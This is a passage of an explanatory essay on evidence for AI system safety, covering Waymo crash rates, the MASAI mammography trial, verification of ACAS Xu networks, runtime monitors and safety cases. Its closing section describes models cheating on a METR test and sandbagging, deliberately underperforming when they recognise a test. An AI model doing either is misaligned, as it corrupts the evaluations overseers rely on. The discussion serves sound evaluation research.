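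Professional drivers would be another natural comparison. A group called Impact NYC claimed that Waymo has a much higher rate of serious and fatal crashes than New York's existing for-hire fleet, though a lower rate of injury crashes overall. Miller, who writes the newsletter *Changing Lanes*, rejects the claim. Waymo says it cannot make such a comparison because no public source has both crash and mileage data for taxi or ride-hailing drivers across a wide range of outcomes.

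The adjustments are incomplete too. Crash rates are higher late at night, but Waymo cannot adjust for time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages. The cities it serves also have little snow, so the results do not apply to places with hard winters.

Critics have objected that Waymo's own staff produced nearly all the analyses. An expert interviewed in The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* agreed that outside evaluators would be more credible, but pointed out that the data were available and nobody else had used them. The IIHS study has since partly addressed this objection, although it relies on mileage that Waymo supplies. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* explains that companies have to report their crashes but not their miles, and no other company publishes its driverless mileage.

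Without mileage data, researchers can compare only what share of crashes is of each type. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* does this for every company that files reports. If intersection crashes make up a smaller share of a company's crashes than of human drivers' crashes, the company may be better at intersections or worse everywhere else, and researchers can't tell which from the shares alone. Crash rates can also differ widely between companies. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), which had mileage for San Francisco, found that Waymo crashed less often per mile than human ride-hail drivers and that its competitor Cruise crashed significantly more often.

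Counting every crash regardless of fault avoids an argument about blame, but it hides which vehicle hit the other. Waymo's smallest significant reduction in injury crashes, 48 percent, is for rear-end crashes. IIHS found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91 percent less often than human drivers did, so in most of the remaining rear-end crashes, someone else probably hit the Waymo. Determining whether the Waymo had braked for no good reason would require judging whether it behaved correctly, which the crash count was meant to avoid.

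The count also depends on some causal judgments. Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its vehicle, because untouched vehicles are not counted in police records either. This keeps the comparison fair, but if a Waymo stopped abruptly and two cars behind it swerved into each other, the crash would not be included in Waymo's crash rate.

### Cancers that appear between screenings

Random assignment can provide a better comparison than statistical adjustment. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI), in southwest Sweden, randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two ways of reading their mammograms, so the two groups should differ only by chance. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that two radiologists read every examination in the control group. In the other group, an AI system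 called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10, and one read the rest. Transpara also marked suspicious areas in examinations that scored 8 or more. Radiologists always decided whether to recall a woman for further tests, so the trial measured the performance of radiologists using AI, not of the AI alone.

A biopsy can settle whether a recalled woman has cancer. Women who are not recalled have no biopsy, so no one can verify on the day whether the radiologist was right to pass their mammograms. The researchers had to wait for interval cancers to find out which women the screening had failed to help. An interval cancer is one that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose between two screening rounds or within two years of the last one.

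*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The interval cancer counts in the table are calculated from the paper's rates of 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
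| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Sensitivity here is the share of all these cancers that the screening found, so with AI it is 338 / (338 + 82). Lång, Josefsson and colleagues decided beforehand to accept the new procedure if it led to at most 20 percent more interval cancers than the old one. They explain in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that they set this margin with the reduced workload in mind, and that about 100,000 women would give them at least an 80 percent chance of showing that the procedure met it.

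The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95 percent interval from 0.65 to 1.18. Since 1.18 is below 1.20, the procedure passed. The result does not establish that AI reduces interval cancers, because the range also includes an increase of up to 18 percent. One radiologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) nevertheless called the 12 percent fall clinically relevant. He added that the trial used one AI system and one type of mammography machine in one country, with fairly experienced radiologists.

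An interval cancer can occur even if nobody misread the mammogram, because some tumours grow after the screening and others do not show up on the image. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists re-examine the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. The radiologists found visible signs of cancer in 37 of the women, or 31 percent.

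If the same share applied to both groups in MASAI, radiologists could have seen only about 25 of the 82 interval cancers and 29 of the 93. Sensitivity to visible cancers would then be about 93 percent with AI and 90 percent without. The lower figures, 80.5 and 73.8 percent, measure how well the screening protects women, while these higher ones would measure how well people read images. Measuring how well people read images again requires a judge. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021) studied 429 interval cancers, and two radiologists had to agree whether to class each earlier mammogram as a true negative, a false negative or "minimal signs", a category for cases that are neither clearly right nor clearly wrong.

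### Cancers that would never have done harm

Some cancers found at screening would never have caused the woman symptoms. Finding one is called overdiagnosis, and it can lead to surgery and other treatment that does her no good. A biopsy identifies cancer cells but cannot show what they would have done without treatment. According to *ESR Essentials*, guidance from the European Society of Breast Imaging, doctors can never tell directly which cancers are overdiagnosed. Published estimates of their share range from 0 to 50 percent, and a more recent study put it at about 15 percent of the cancers found at screening.

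The MASAI results leave room for doubt about how much women benefit when AI finds more cancers. The trial assigned women at random to screening with or without AI, so about the same number in each group should have had cancer. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. Chance aside, the other 65 correspond to cancers that remained undiscovered in the control group. Some of those would be found at a later screening, when they might be harder to treat, and others might never have caused harm.

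The types of cancer give some indication. Of the 76 additional cancers, 53 were invasive, and most of these were small. The other 23 were in situ, meaning that they had not spread into the surrounding tissue. About half of these were high grade, which often becomes invasive. The rest were intermediate grade, and Hernström and colleagues acknowledge that these could add to overdiagnosis. In *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel takes the extra cancers to suggest a real benefit. This is a reasonable interpretation of the tumour types, but it is an inference about groups that nobody can check for any one woman.

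Following the same women for longer would help only partly. *Overdiagnosis in breast cancer screening* explains that a trial could measure overdiagnosis if its control group were never screened and researchers followed both groups for at least two decades or until death. No trial has met both conditions. Both groups in MASAI were screened, so the trial can at most show whether one screening procedure leads to more overdiagnosis than the other.

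If 15 percent of the cancers found at screening were harmless in both groups, the AI procedure found about 65 more harmful cancers and 11 more harmless ones. All 76 are successes if the task is to find cancer, but about 11 are false alarms if the task is to find cancer that would do harm, and no pathologist could tell which ones. Estimates of overdiagnosis also vary because researchers define it differently. *Overdiagnosis Due to Screening Mammography for Breast Cancer* attributes some of the variation to whether researchers divide by all screened women or only by those with a diagnosis, and whether they include in situ cancers.

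### When the figures arrive

Outcome counts come late because harm has to occur before it can be counted. The first women in MASAI had their mammograms in April 2021, and the final results came out in January 2026. By then the manufacturer had updated the AI system from version 1.7, which the trial used, to version 2.1. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared the two on Norwegian data. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5 percent of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1 percent, but did no better on interval cancers. A hospital that installs the new version will therefore send a somewhat different set of women to double reading than the trial did.

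Waymo pools the miles of all its software versions, because splitting them would leave too few for each. It drives about 4 million miles a week. By the 3/*p* rule, a new version would need about 14 million miles without a serious crash, or three and a half weeks of driving, to show that it is no worse than human drivers. It would need about 271 million, or well over a year, to show that it is no worse than the existing fleet, which had 3 such crashes in 271.3 million miles. Waymo could easily release several more versions in that time. The company relies on a separate safety case to approve each release and treats the crash record as a later check. It still reports no separate rate for fatal crashes, because it has not driven far enough to measure one.

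Improvements are harder to measure for smaller operators because they have fewer accidents to count. Suppose trains with drivers hit two people a year on a small railway, and automatic trains would halve that. Over five years, the railway would expect five collisions with automatic trains instead of ten. The 95 percent confidence interval for a count of five runs from 1.6 to 11.7, which includes ten, so the railway couldn't rule out that the new trains were no better.

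### Near misses as an earlier signal

Less serious events occur more often, so their rates can be estimated sooner. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) reports that 6.1 million miles with trained operators on board were enough to detect moderate to large differences in the rates of low-severity events, but not of severe ones. Near misses are even more frequent. Suppose a fleet has 50 near misses a month and one crash for every 1,000 near misses. If the danger doubles, near misses rise to 100 in the first month, while crashes go from one every 20 months to one every 10, a change that would take years to detect.

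*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) recommends building such signals into a system of safety performance indicators. These are measurements from operation that the developer ties to particular claims in the safety case, as the UL 4600 standard sets out. They include lagging indicators, such as crashes, and leading ones, such as near misses, which aviation already investigates. If a safety case claimed that the train brakes hard for no reason at most once in 10,000 kilometres, an indicator would count those events. If the rate were higher, the developer would learn before anyone was hurt that the claim was false.

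But a near miss can be defined in many ways. One of the most common measures is time to collision, the gap between two vehicles divided by the speed at which it is closing. *Network-level Safety Metrics for Overall Traffic Safety Assessment* (2022) groups the alternatives into measures of time, distance and deceleration, and these can disagree. Suppose car A is 20 metres behind the vehicle ahead and closing at 10 metres a second, while car B is 3 metres behind the vehicle ahead and closing at 1 metre a second. Their times to collision are 2 and 3 seconds, but to avoid a crash car A must brake at 2.5 metres per second squared and car B at less than 0.2.

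| Invented rule for a near miss | First car | Second car |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 2.5 seconds to collision | Yes | No |
| Gap of less than 5 metres | No | Yes |
| Must brake harder than 3 metres per second squared | No | No |

A program can apply each rule exactly, so the dispute is now about which rule captures danger rather than about labels, and only a record of real crashes could settle it. A software update can also change how an indicator relates to crashes. If new software brakes earlier and harder, an indicator based on hard braking will show worse performance even if crashes become rarer.

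Other leading measures depend on human judgment. *A Finite-Sampling, Operational Domain Specific, and Provably Unbiased Connected and Automated Vehicle* (2021) mentions traffic violations and disengagements, in which a safety driver takes over from the software. A nervous safety driver takes over more often than a relaxed one, so the same software can have different disengagement rates.

If the railway counted how often a train passed within one metre of a person, it would normally get the data from the train's own detector. If the detector missed a man in a dark coat and the train passed half a metre from him, the log would not include the near miss. A worse detector could therefore report fewer near misses. A camera beside the track would provide an independent record, but someone would still have to watch the video and decide whether the dark shape was a person.

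## Checking only what can be specified, and combining the evidence

A railway does not need to know whether a dark shape was a person to know that a train was going too fast to stop. It can leave the detector's task loosely specified and write an exact rule for what the whole train must never do. Suppose the signalling equipment has confirmed that the next *D* metres of track are clear of other trains. If the train travels at *v* metres a second, and its brakes take *t* seconds to act and then slow it by *a* metres per second squared, the rule is

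*v* × *t* + *v*² / (2 × *a*) ≤ *D*

At 25 metres a second, with *t* = 2 and *a* = 0.8, the train needs 50 + 391 = 441 metres to stop. It obeys the rule with 450 metres of clear track and breaks it with 400.

A safety property is a rule that something bad must never happen, such as "keep five metres from obstacles". Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021), in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, favour rules for the whole system over rules for its perception. They consider it unrealistic to specify human-level perception formally for inputs as large as images, whereas the five-metre rule is easy to write down. The railway still needs a way to locate obstacles, and that task can itself be loosely specified.

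### Testing a property and proving it

Even a million runs in which the train obeys the rule do not prove the property, because the next run may differ from all of them, and a single violation would disprove it. Sifakis accepts that results for a flight controller can be conclusive, but in that case engineers also have a mathematical model of the system.

A proof can cover every case at once, even for a neural network. Take an invented network that receives the distance *d* to an obstacle, in kilometres, and calculates a braking score:

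*s* = 2 × max(0, 1 − *d*) − max(0, *d* − 0.4)

The ReLU function, max(0, *x*), turns negative numbers into zero and is a common building block of neural networks. The train brakes if *s* is above 0.8. The property is that it brakes for every obstacle up to half a kilometre away.

One way to prove this is to search for a counterexample, which would be a distance between 0 and 0.5 kilometres with a score of 0.8 or less. The first ReLU always outputs 1 − *d*, because 1 − *d* is positive throughout this range. The second has two cases. Up to 0.4 kilometres, it outputs zero, so *s* = 2 − 2*d*, which is at least 1.2. Beyond 0.4 kilometres, *s* = 2.4 − 3*d*, which is at least 0.9. Neither case allows a score of 0.8 or less, so the property holds for all of the infinitely many distances in the range. If the train braked only above a score of 1, the search would find a counterexample, such as 0.48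 kilometres, where the score is 0.96.

### ACAS Xu

Researchers have used this kind of proof most on ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. An early version looked up its advice in a very large table. The table's inputs were the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they would no longer be separated in height, and the previous advice. For each combination of inputs, the table held scores for five options: no turn, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

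The table took up about two gigabytes, which is a lot for an aircraft's computer, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to approximate it in under three megabytes. Each network covers one combination of previous advice (five options) and time (nine values), takes the other five quantities as inputs, and contains 300 ReLUs. Each ReLU has two cases, so a network has 2³⁰⁰ combinations (about 10⁹⁰), far too many to check one by one.

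Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, avoided most of the case splits by extending the simplex method, a standard algorithm for solving systems of linear equations and inequalities. Their algorithm first looks for a counterexample while ignoring the ReLUs, then repairs the values that violate them. It splits a ReLU into its two cases only if the repairs keep failing. If every branch of the search ends in a contradiction, no counterexample exists.

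They checked ten properties. One requires that the network not rate "no turn" as the best advice when the other aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost directly ahead and flying towards the network's own aircraft. They proved this for 42 networks. Some other searches ran out of time, and some found counterexamples.

Later tools prove such properties much faster, and the ACAS Xu networks have become a standard benchmark for them. But most of these proofs concern a single piece of advice, while a collision depends on a series of them. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) analyses the series under assumptions that favour the system, namely perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows the advice instantly, and an intruder that flies straight. It still finds starting positions from which the networks' advice leads to a collision. The networks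 can therefore satisfy a property proven for single decisions and still fail at the task.

Even a perfect copy of the table would have reproduced any errors in it. The table's designers calculated it from a model of how aircraft move and from penalties for collisions and needless turns. If the model underestimates how sharply other aircraft turn, the table contains bad advice. The designers also had to judge how heavily to penalize a needless turn relative to a collision, and no proof about the networks can check that judgment.

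The history of aviation suggests that gaps in the requirements matter more than failures to meet them. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, write that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify the system against its safety requirements. They attribute the failures to requirements that did not cover all the hazards. They cite the Boeing 737 crashes involving the MCAS flight-control software, whose requirements did not address a fault in a single sensor.

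Proof also becomes much harder as networks grow. ACAS Xu's networks have five inputs each, while a camera image can have millions of pixels. Bensalem and colleagues explain that proof methods can handle only a limited number of neurons, or allow only a limited number of inputs to vary. For images, these methods usually check local robustness, which means that small changes to a particular image do not change the output. A detector that is consistently wrong passes this check, just as it passes a metamorphic test.

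### A simple component that guards a complex one

Engineers can sometimes check the network's outputs while the system runs instead of proving anything about the network itself. A runtime monitor, or guard, is a separate component that intervenes when a stated condition is broken. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) start from the principle that engineers need near-complete understanding of any component that safety depends on. They consider this infeasible for machine learning, so they would trust the learned component as little as possible and surround it with simpler systems, some of which engineers can verify by conventional means.

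A learned driving system on the train might propose a new speed several times a second. Before the train accepts a proposal, the monitor calculates the stopping distance. Suppose the train has 450 metres of clear track and the driving system proposes 26 metres a second. The train would need 52 + 422.5 = 474.5 metres to stop, so the monitor rejects the proposal and can brake if necessary. The railway then has to verify a few lines of arithmetic, the brakes, the speed sensor and the signalling data, but not the driving system.

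A guard is useful when an answer is hard to find but easy to check, and it can work without a detailed description of the system it guards. As Bloomfield and Rushby point out, operators can monitor a reactor core with a few measurements of temperature, pressure, flow and nuclear activity, and shut it down if the readings leave a safe range.

Guards can also reduce the amount of testing. Suppose the driving system proposes a dangerous speed once in 100 hours, and the monitor fails to stop one in 10,000 of these proposals. The train then takes a dangerous speed at a rate of

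10⁻² per hour × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁶ per hour

The railway would need to run the complete train for about 3 million hours without a failure to show this rate. To show that the monitor fails at most once in 10,000 demands, the railway needs 30,000 dangerous proposals, which it can generate in a simulator. The multiplication is valid only if the simulated proposals resemble the ones the driving system makes. A monitor that catches random excessive speeds may miss the errors its driving system tends to make.

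### When the monitor also has to recognise people

The stopping-distance rule prevents collisions with other trains because the track circuits detect them, but it doesn't protect a person on the track. To prevent that collision too, the monitor would have to detect people, which is the loosely specified task the railway was trying to avoid.

Whether this objection succeeds depends on what information the guard needs. Bloomfield and Rushby contrast a guard that keeps a drone inside a geofence, a boundary drawn on a map, with one for a self-driving car. The drone's guard needs only the drone's position, so engineers can verify it. The car's guard also needs the positions and actions of other road users. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) accept in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* that such a guard may itself need AI, because perception is difficult without it.

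The cheapest arrangement is to give the monitor the same list of detected objects as the driving system. The monitor can then catch bad decisions about people on the list but not the absence of someone from it. Suppose nine in ten of the dangerous proposals come from bad decisions and one in ten from people the detector missed. The monitor stops all but one in 10,000 of the bad decisions and none of the others. The combined rate is

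0.009 × 0.0001 + 0.001 × 1 ≈ 0.001 per hour

This is about a thousand times the rate calculated above, and nearly all of it comes from missed people, so improving the monitor's arithmetic would not change it.

Another arrangement is to add a second detector with different sensors and training data. Bloomfield and Rushby have little doubt that such diversity makes a system more reliable overall, but they say it is very hard to calculate by how much, because engineers cannot assume that the two components fail independently. They conclude that diversity probably improves safety significantly but adds much less to confidence in the result. A railway might therefore be right to install a second detector even if doing so doesn't justify claiming a particular failure rate.

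The railway could also have the monitor check for something easier to specify. A laser scanner can check for any object more than 30 centimetres high between the rails, and the monitor can brake for all of them. Nobody has to define "person", and testers can place boxes of known size on the track and count the misses exactly. However, the train will also stop for bushes and rubbish, and it may not stop for a thin person lying flat, one of the most important cases, because that person may be lower than 30 centimetres.

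Bloomfield and Rushby want engineers to concentrate on using AI safely instead of trying to make the AI itself safe. Their advice is easier to follow for a train or an aircraft, which contains a lot of conventional equipment, than for a language model that does office work, where, as they acknowledge, correctness is difficult to specify or check. They call for AI checkers that are "demonstrably more reliable than the systems they monitor". To demonstrate that, someone would have to measure the checker's errors on the same loosely specified task.

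The National Academies committee took a similar position on the learned component in its 2025 report. It judged that statistical learning alone cannot close the gap between ordinary error rates and 10⁻⁹, which leaves the remaining reduction in risk to other means. The committee did not rule out machine learning in safety-critical systems, and it set out research that might make such use possible.

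### From classification errors to a stopped car

Where no guard can remove a detector's errors, engineers can calculate how often those errors cause the whole system to break a rule. Badithela and colleagues do this for a simulated car approaching a stretch of pavement that has a pedestrian, another object or nothing on it. The car must stop just before the stretch if a pedestrian is there, and must not stop otherwise. At each step a classifier labels what is on the pavement, and the controller treats the label as true.

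They describe the classifier by a confusion matrix. Each column below gives the probability of each label for one true state.

| Label | Pedestrian | Object | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 10/15 | 2/15 | 3/15 |
| Object | 2/15 | 11/15 | 2/15 |
| Nothing | 3/15 | 2/15 | 10/15 |

The method treats each combination of position and speed as a state. It finds the probability of moving from one state to another by adding up the probabilities of all labels that would make the controller take that step. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the next step depends only on the current state. A program then calculates the probability that the car obeys the rule.

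Two cases can be worked out by hand for a car that never exceeds one cell per step. The car can stop in a single step, so only the last label matters, and it stops only when that label is "pedestrian". If the pavement holds an object, the car has a 13/15 (87 percent) chance of correctly driving on. If there is a pedestrian, it has a 10/15 (67 percent) chance of stopping.

A car that starts at ten cells per step has 55 cells in which to stop. It has to slow down by one at every step, because 10 + 9 + 8 and so on down to 1 makes 55. The controller slows down for objects as well as pedestrians, so in the first nine steps either label will do, with a probability of 12/15. The last label has to be "pedestrian". The chance of stopping in the right place is

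(12/15)⁹ × 10/15 ≈ 0.0895

The paper gives this product as 0.895, but the correct value is about 0.09. With the same classifier, the slow car stops for two in three pedestrians and the fast one for about one in eleven. A score for the classifier alone would not show this difference.

The two requirements also conflict. Badithela and colleagues found that when a vehicle's classifier is tuned to miss fewer pedestrians, the vehicle stops for them more often, but also stops more often when nobody is there. They conclude that maximising recall or precision alone will not satisfy all the rules. Someone still has to decide how many needless stops to accept to avoid missing one pedestrian.

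Multiplying the probabilities assumes that, given the true state, the label at each step is independent of the others. In the earlier examples this assumption made systems look safer than they were, but here it can make them look less safe. If the classifier gives a stationary pedestrian the same label in all ten steps, the fast car stops whenever that label is right, which is 67 percent of the time rather than the 9 percent calculated by assuming independence. Engineers therefore need to know how the errors combine before they can tell whether assuming independence overstates or understates safety.

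Uncertain labels also matter more after so many multiplications. Suppose disputed test images mean that the classifier's score of 12/15, or 0.80, could be anywhere from 0.75 to 0.85. The car's probability of getting through the first nine steps then ranges from 8 to 23 percent, with the highest value about three times the lowest.

### A human and an AI as two checkers

Developers often rely on a person to catch what the AI misses. Suppose a railway worker watching the video misses 5 percent of the people on the track and the detector misses 10 percent. If either can stop the train, a collision requires both to miss the same person. If their misses are independent, both will miss 0.5 percent of the people on the track (5% × 10%).

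*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) uses this kind of calculation to criticise LabSafety Bench, which tests how well AI models recognise laboratory hazards. The benchmark's creators judged models unsafe to deploy because none passed 70 percent on hazard identification. Radpour argues that a model that falls well below a high standard can still be useful if it catches hazards that people overlook. A person who misses 20 percent of hazards and a model that misses 40 percent would together miss 8 percent. A tired person who misses half and a model that misses 30 percent would together miss 15 percent.

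All of these results come from multiplying the two miss rates. In general, though, the share of cases both miss equals the human's miss rate times the share of the human's misses that the AI also misses. For the railway worker and the detector, the share both miss can be anywhere from 0 to 5 percent.

| Share of the worker's misses that the detector also misses | People missed by both |
|---|---|
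| None | 0% |
| 10 percent (independent) | 0.5% |
| Half | 2.5% |
| All | 5% |

Radpour recognises that correlated errors are the most dangerous case, but expects an advisory AI's errors to be largely uncorrelated with lapses of human attention, since a model does not get tired. This is plausible when a worker looks away from the screen, but less plausible when the person to be detected is hard for both the worker and the AI to find, such as a man in a dark coat at dusk. The paper includes no measurements of the correlation, which probably differs between tasks.

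The worker may also become less careful because the detector is there. Suppose the worker starts checking only half of the scenes in which the detector reports nobody. The worker then misses everyone in the unchecked half and 5 percent of the people in the other half, or 52.5 percent of the people in those scenes. The detector finds 90 percent of all the people, but the pair still misses 10% × 52.5% = 5.25 percent, slightly more than the 5 percent the worker missed when working alone and paying attention.

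Testing the worker and the detector together is safer than calculating their joint performance from separate tests. Radpour cites clinical research in which diagnostic errors fell from 22 to 12 percent when doctors used AI support. A result like that already includes the effects of any complacency and any correlation between the doctors' errors and the AI's. The railway could stage 2,000 scenes with people in them. At a 5 percent miss rate, the worker would miss about 100, and the railway could count how many of those the detector also missed. If the detector missed 10, that would be 10 percent of the worker's misses, give or take about 6 points, and the joint miss rate would be roughly 0.2 to 0.8 percent. The worker must be doing the normal job with the detector running, or the test will leave out the effect of complacency.

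### Combining the evidence in a safety case

By now the railway might have a verified monitor, a test of the detector, a trial with workers and a fence along part of the line. None of these shows on its own that the train is safe. A safety case has to connect them, usually by supporting a top-level claim with narrower claims and supporting those with evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, propose a stricter form in which each step should be deductive, meaning that if the narrower claims are true, the wider claim must be true as well.

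Assurance 2.0 builds the whole argument from five kinds of step. The railway examples here are invented.

| Step | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Concretion | Makes a vague claim exact | "Safe" becomes "at most one collision with a person in ten million kilometres" |
| Decomposition | Divides a claim into parts | Separate claims for stations, crossings and open line |
| Substitution | Replaces one claim with another that supports it | A claim about people on the line becomes one about test scenes |
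| Calculation | Works out a value from other values | Stopping distance from speed and braking |
| Evidence incorporation | Attaches a result to a claim | The report of a brake test |

In the second step, claims about stations, crossings and open line deductively prove a claim about the railway only if there is nowhere else on it where a train can hit someone. Assurance 2.0 makes the author state this condition as a separate side-claim. If someone points out that the railway also has a depot, the argument has a visible gap, and the author has to add a fourth claim or exclude the depot from the scope.

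Loose specifications usually cause trouble at the substitution step. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish what somebody measured from the useful claim they want to draw from it. For example, somebody might measure that a detector missed nobody in 30,000 scenes. The useful claim that it misses fewer than one person in 10,000 in service follows only if the scenes are independent and representative, the detector does not change and the labels are right. Anyone making the argument has to cite the theory that connects the measurement to the claim and show that its conditions hold. In Bloomfield and Rushby's view, current AI evaluations lack such theories and provide very low confidence.

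Anyone can attach a doubt, called a defeater, to any part of the argument. A reviewer of the detector's test might write that labellers disagreed about 900 of the scenes. The railway has to refute this doubt with evidence or accept it openly as a remaining risk. It could measure where people stood, or narrow the claim to people between the rails. It cannot leave the doubt out just because most of the labellers agreed.

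Assurance 2.0 also addresses how much each piece of evidence should change anyone's mind. Suppose an engineer thinks a detector is equally likely to be good or bad, and that a good one would pass a certain test 99 percent of the time. If a bad one would pass 90 percent of the time, a pass raises the probability that the detector is good only from 50 to 52 percent. If a bad one would pass 5 percent of the time, a pass raises it to 95 percent. Even a large set of passed tests is therefore weak evidence if nearly any detector would pass them.

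Even strong evidence can leave a lot of doubt when an argument needs many claims to be true. Suppose a safety case depends on ten claims and the railway is 95 percent confident in each. Adding up the ten 5 percent doubts, which is the cautious approach, leaves only 50 percent confidence that all ten claims are true. If the doubts are independent, the figure is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. Reporting only the 95 percent confidence in each claim would make the safety case seem much stronger.

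Repeated evidence can also create false confidence when the results depend on the same labels. If the tests of both detectors and the trial with workers all use labels that miss people at dusk, all three results will overstate performance, and their agreement adds no further evidence. Drawing them as three separate branches of an argument hides this dependence.

Bloomfield and Rushby name complacency and confirmation bias as the main dangers of the exercise. They suggest writing counter-cases, which argue that the system is unsafe. They also ask that an accepted argument be "indefeasible", meaning that its reviewers cannot think of any new information that would change their verdict. This standard is demanding, but it still depends on who the reviewers are. Engineers who have never seen someone lying between the rails may sincerely fail to imagine it. Their deductive argument would then be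 valid but reach a false conclusion, because its list of hazards is incomplete.

Some claims need much less of this support because the design rules out the hazard. Bloomfield and Rushby compare two ways to argue that a civil nuclear reactor cannot explode like a bomb. One is to calculate that the fuel is very unlikely to melt into a dangerous arrangement. The other, which is much stronger, is to show that the core does not contain enough of the right material. The railway could similarly measure how well its detector finds people at a level crossing, or replace the crossing with a bridge. The bridge costs more, but the argument that it is safe does not depend on anyone's labels.

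### What tests of a general-purpose model can establish

Developers of large language models also write safety cases, and some of these rest on the claim that a model cannot do a particular dangerous thing, such as break into a well-protected computer. This is a "never" property, so tests can refute it but not establish it. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that testing gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, because a model that fails a task may succeed with better instructions, additional training or more suitable tools.

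In one example from 2024, GPT-4 Turbo at first succeeded in 5 percent of cases on a test of exploiting a common type of software flaw. Other researchers then gave the same model better tools and a different way of working, and it succeeded in 71 percent of cases on the first attempt and in all of them when allowed several attempts. A safety case that took 5 percent as the model's limit would have understated it by a factor of 20, even though the original results were counted correctly.

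The lower bound holds only if the success is real, which somebody must judge. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, counting cheating as success changed the estimate from about 11 hours to more than 270. Only the 11-hour figure could serve as a lower bound on what the model had done without cheating. A test also demonstrates a skill only under the test's own conditions. Barnett and Thiergart note that a 60 percent score on a set of security questions predicts the score on similar questions, but real tasks do not come from that set.

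Evaluators could support a more limited claim about misuse if they were better than any attacker at getting dangerous work out of a model. If they failed, it would be reasonable to expect attackers to fail too. The evaluators' advantage might be access to versions of the model without its safety training, or the ability to train it further on the dangerous task. This advantage disappears if the developer publishes the model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine its behaviour) or someone steals them. In any case, Barnett and Thiergart doubt that evaluators could match a well-funded state.

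The same reasoning does not work if the concern is what the model might do on its own initiative. A model that could recognise a test might deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Further training can sometimes bring out a hidden skill, but only if the trainers have examples of that skill. Evaluators can also set up a "honeypot", a situation where the model could apparently do harm unnoticed. If it does harm, they have learned something definite, but if it does not, it may either be harmless or have recognised the honeypot, and the recorded behaviour would be the same.
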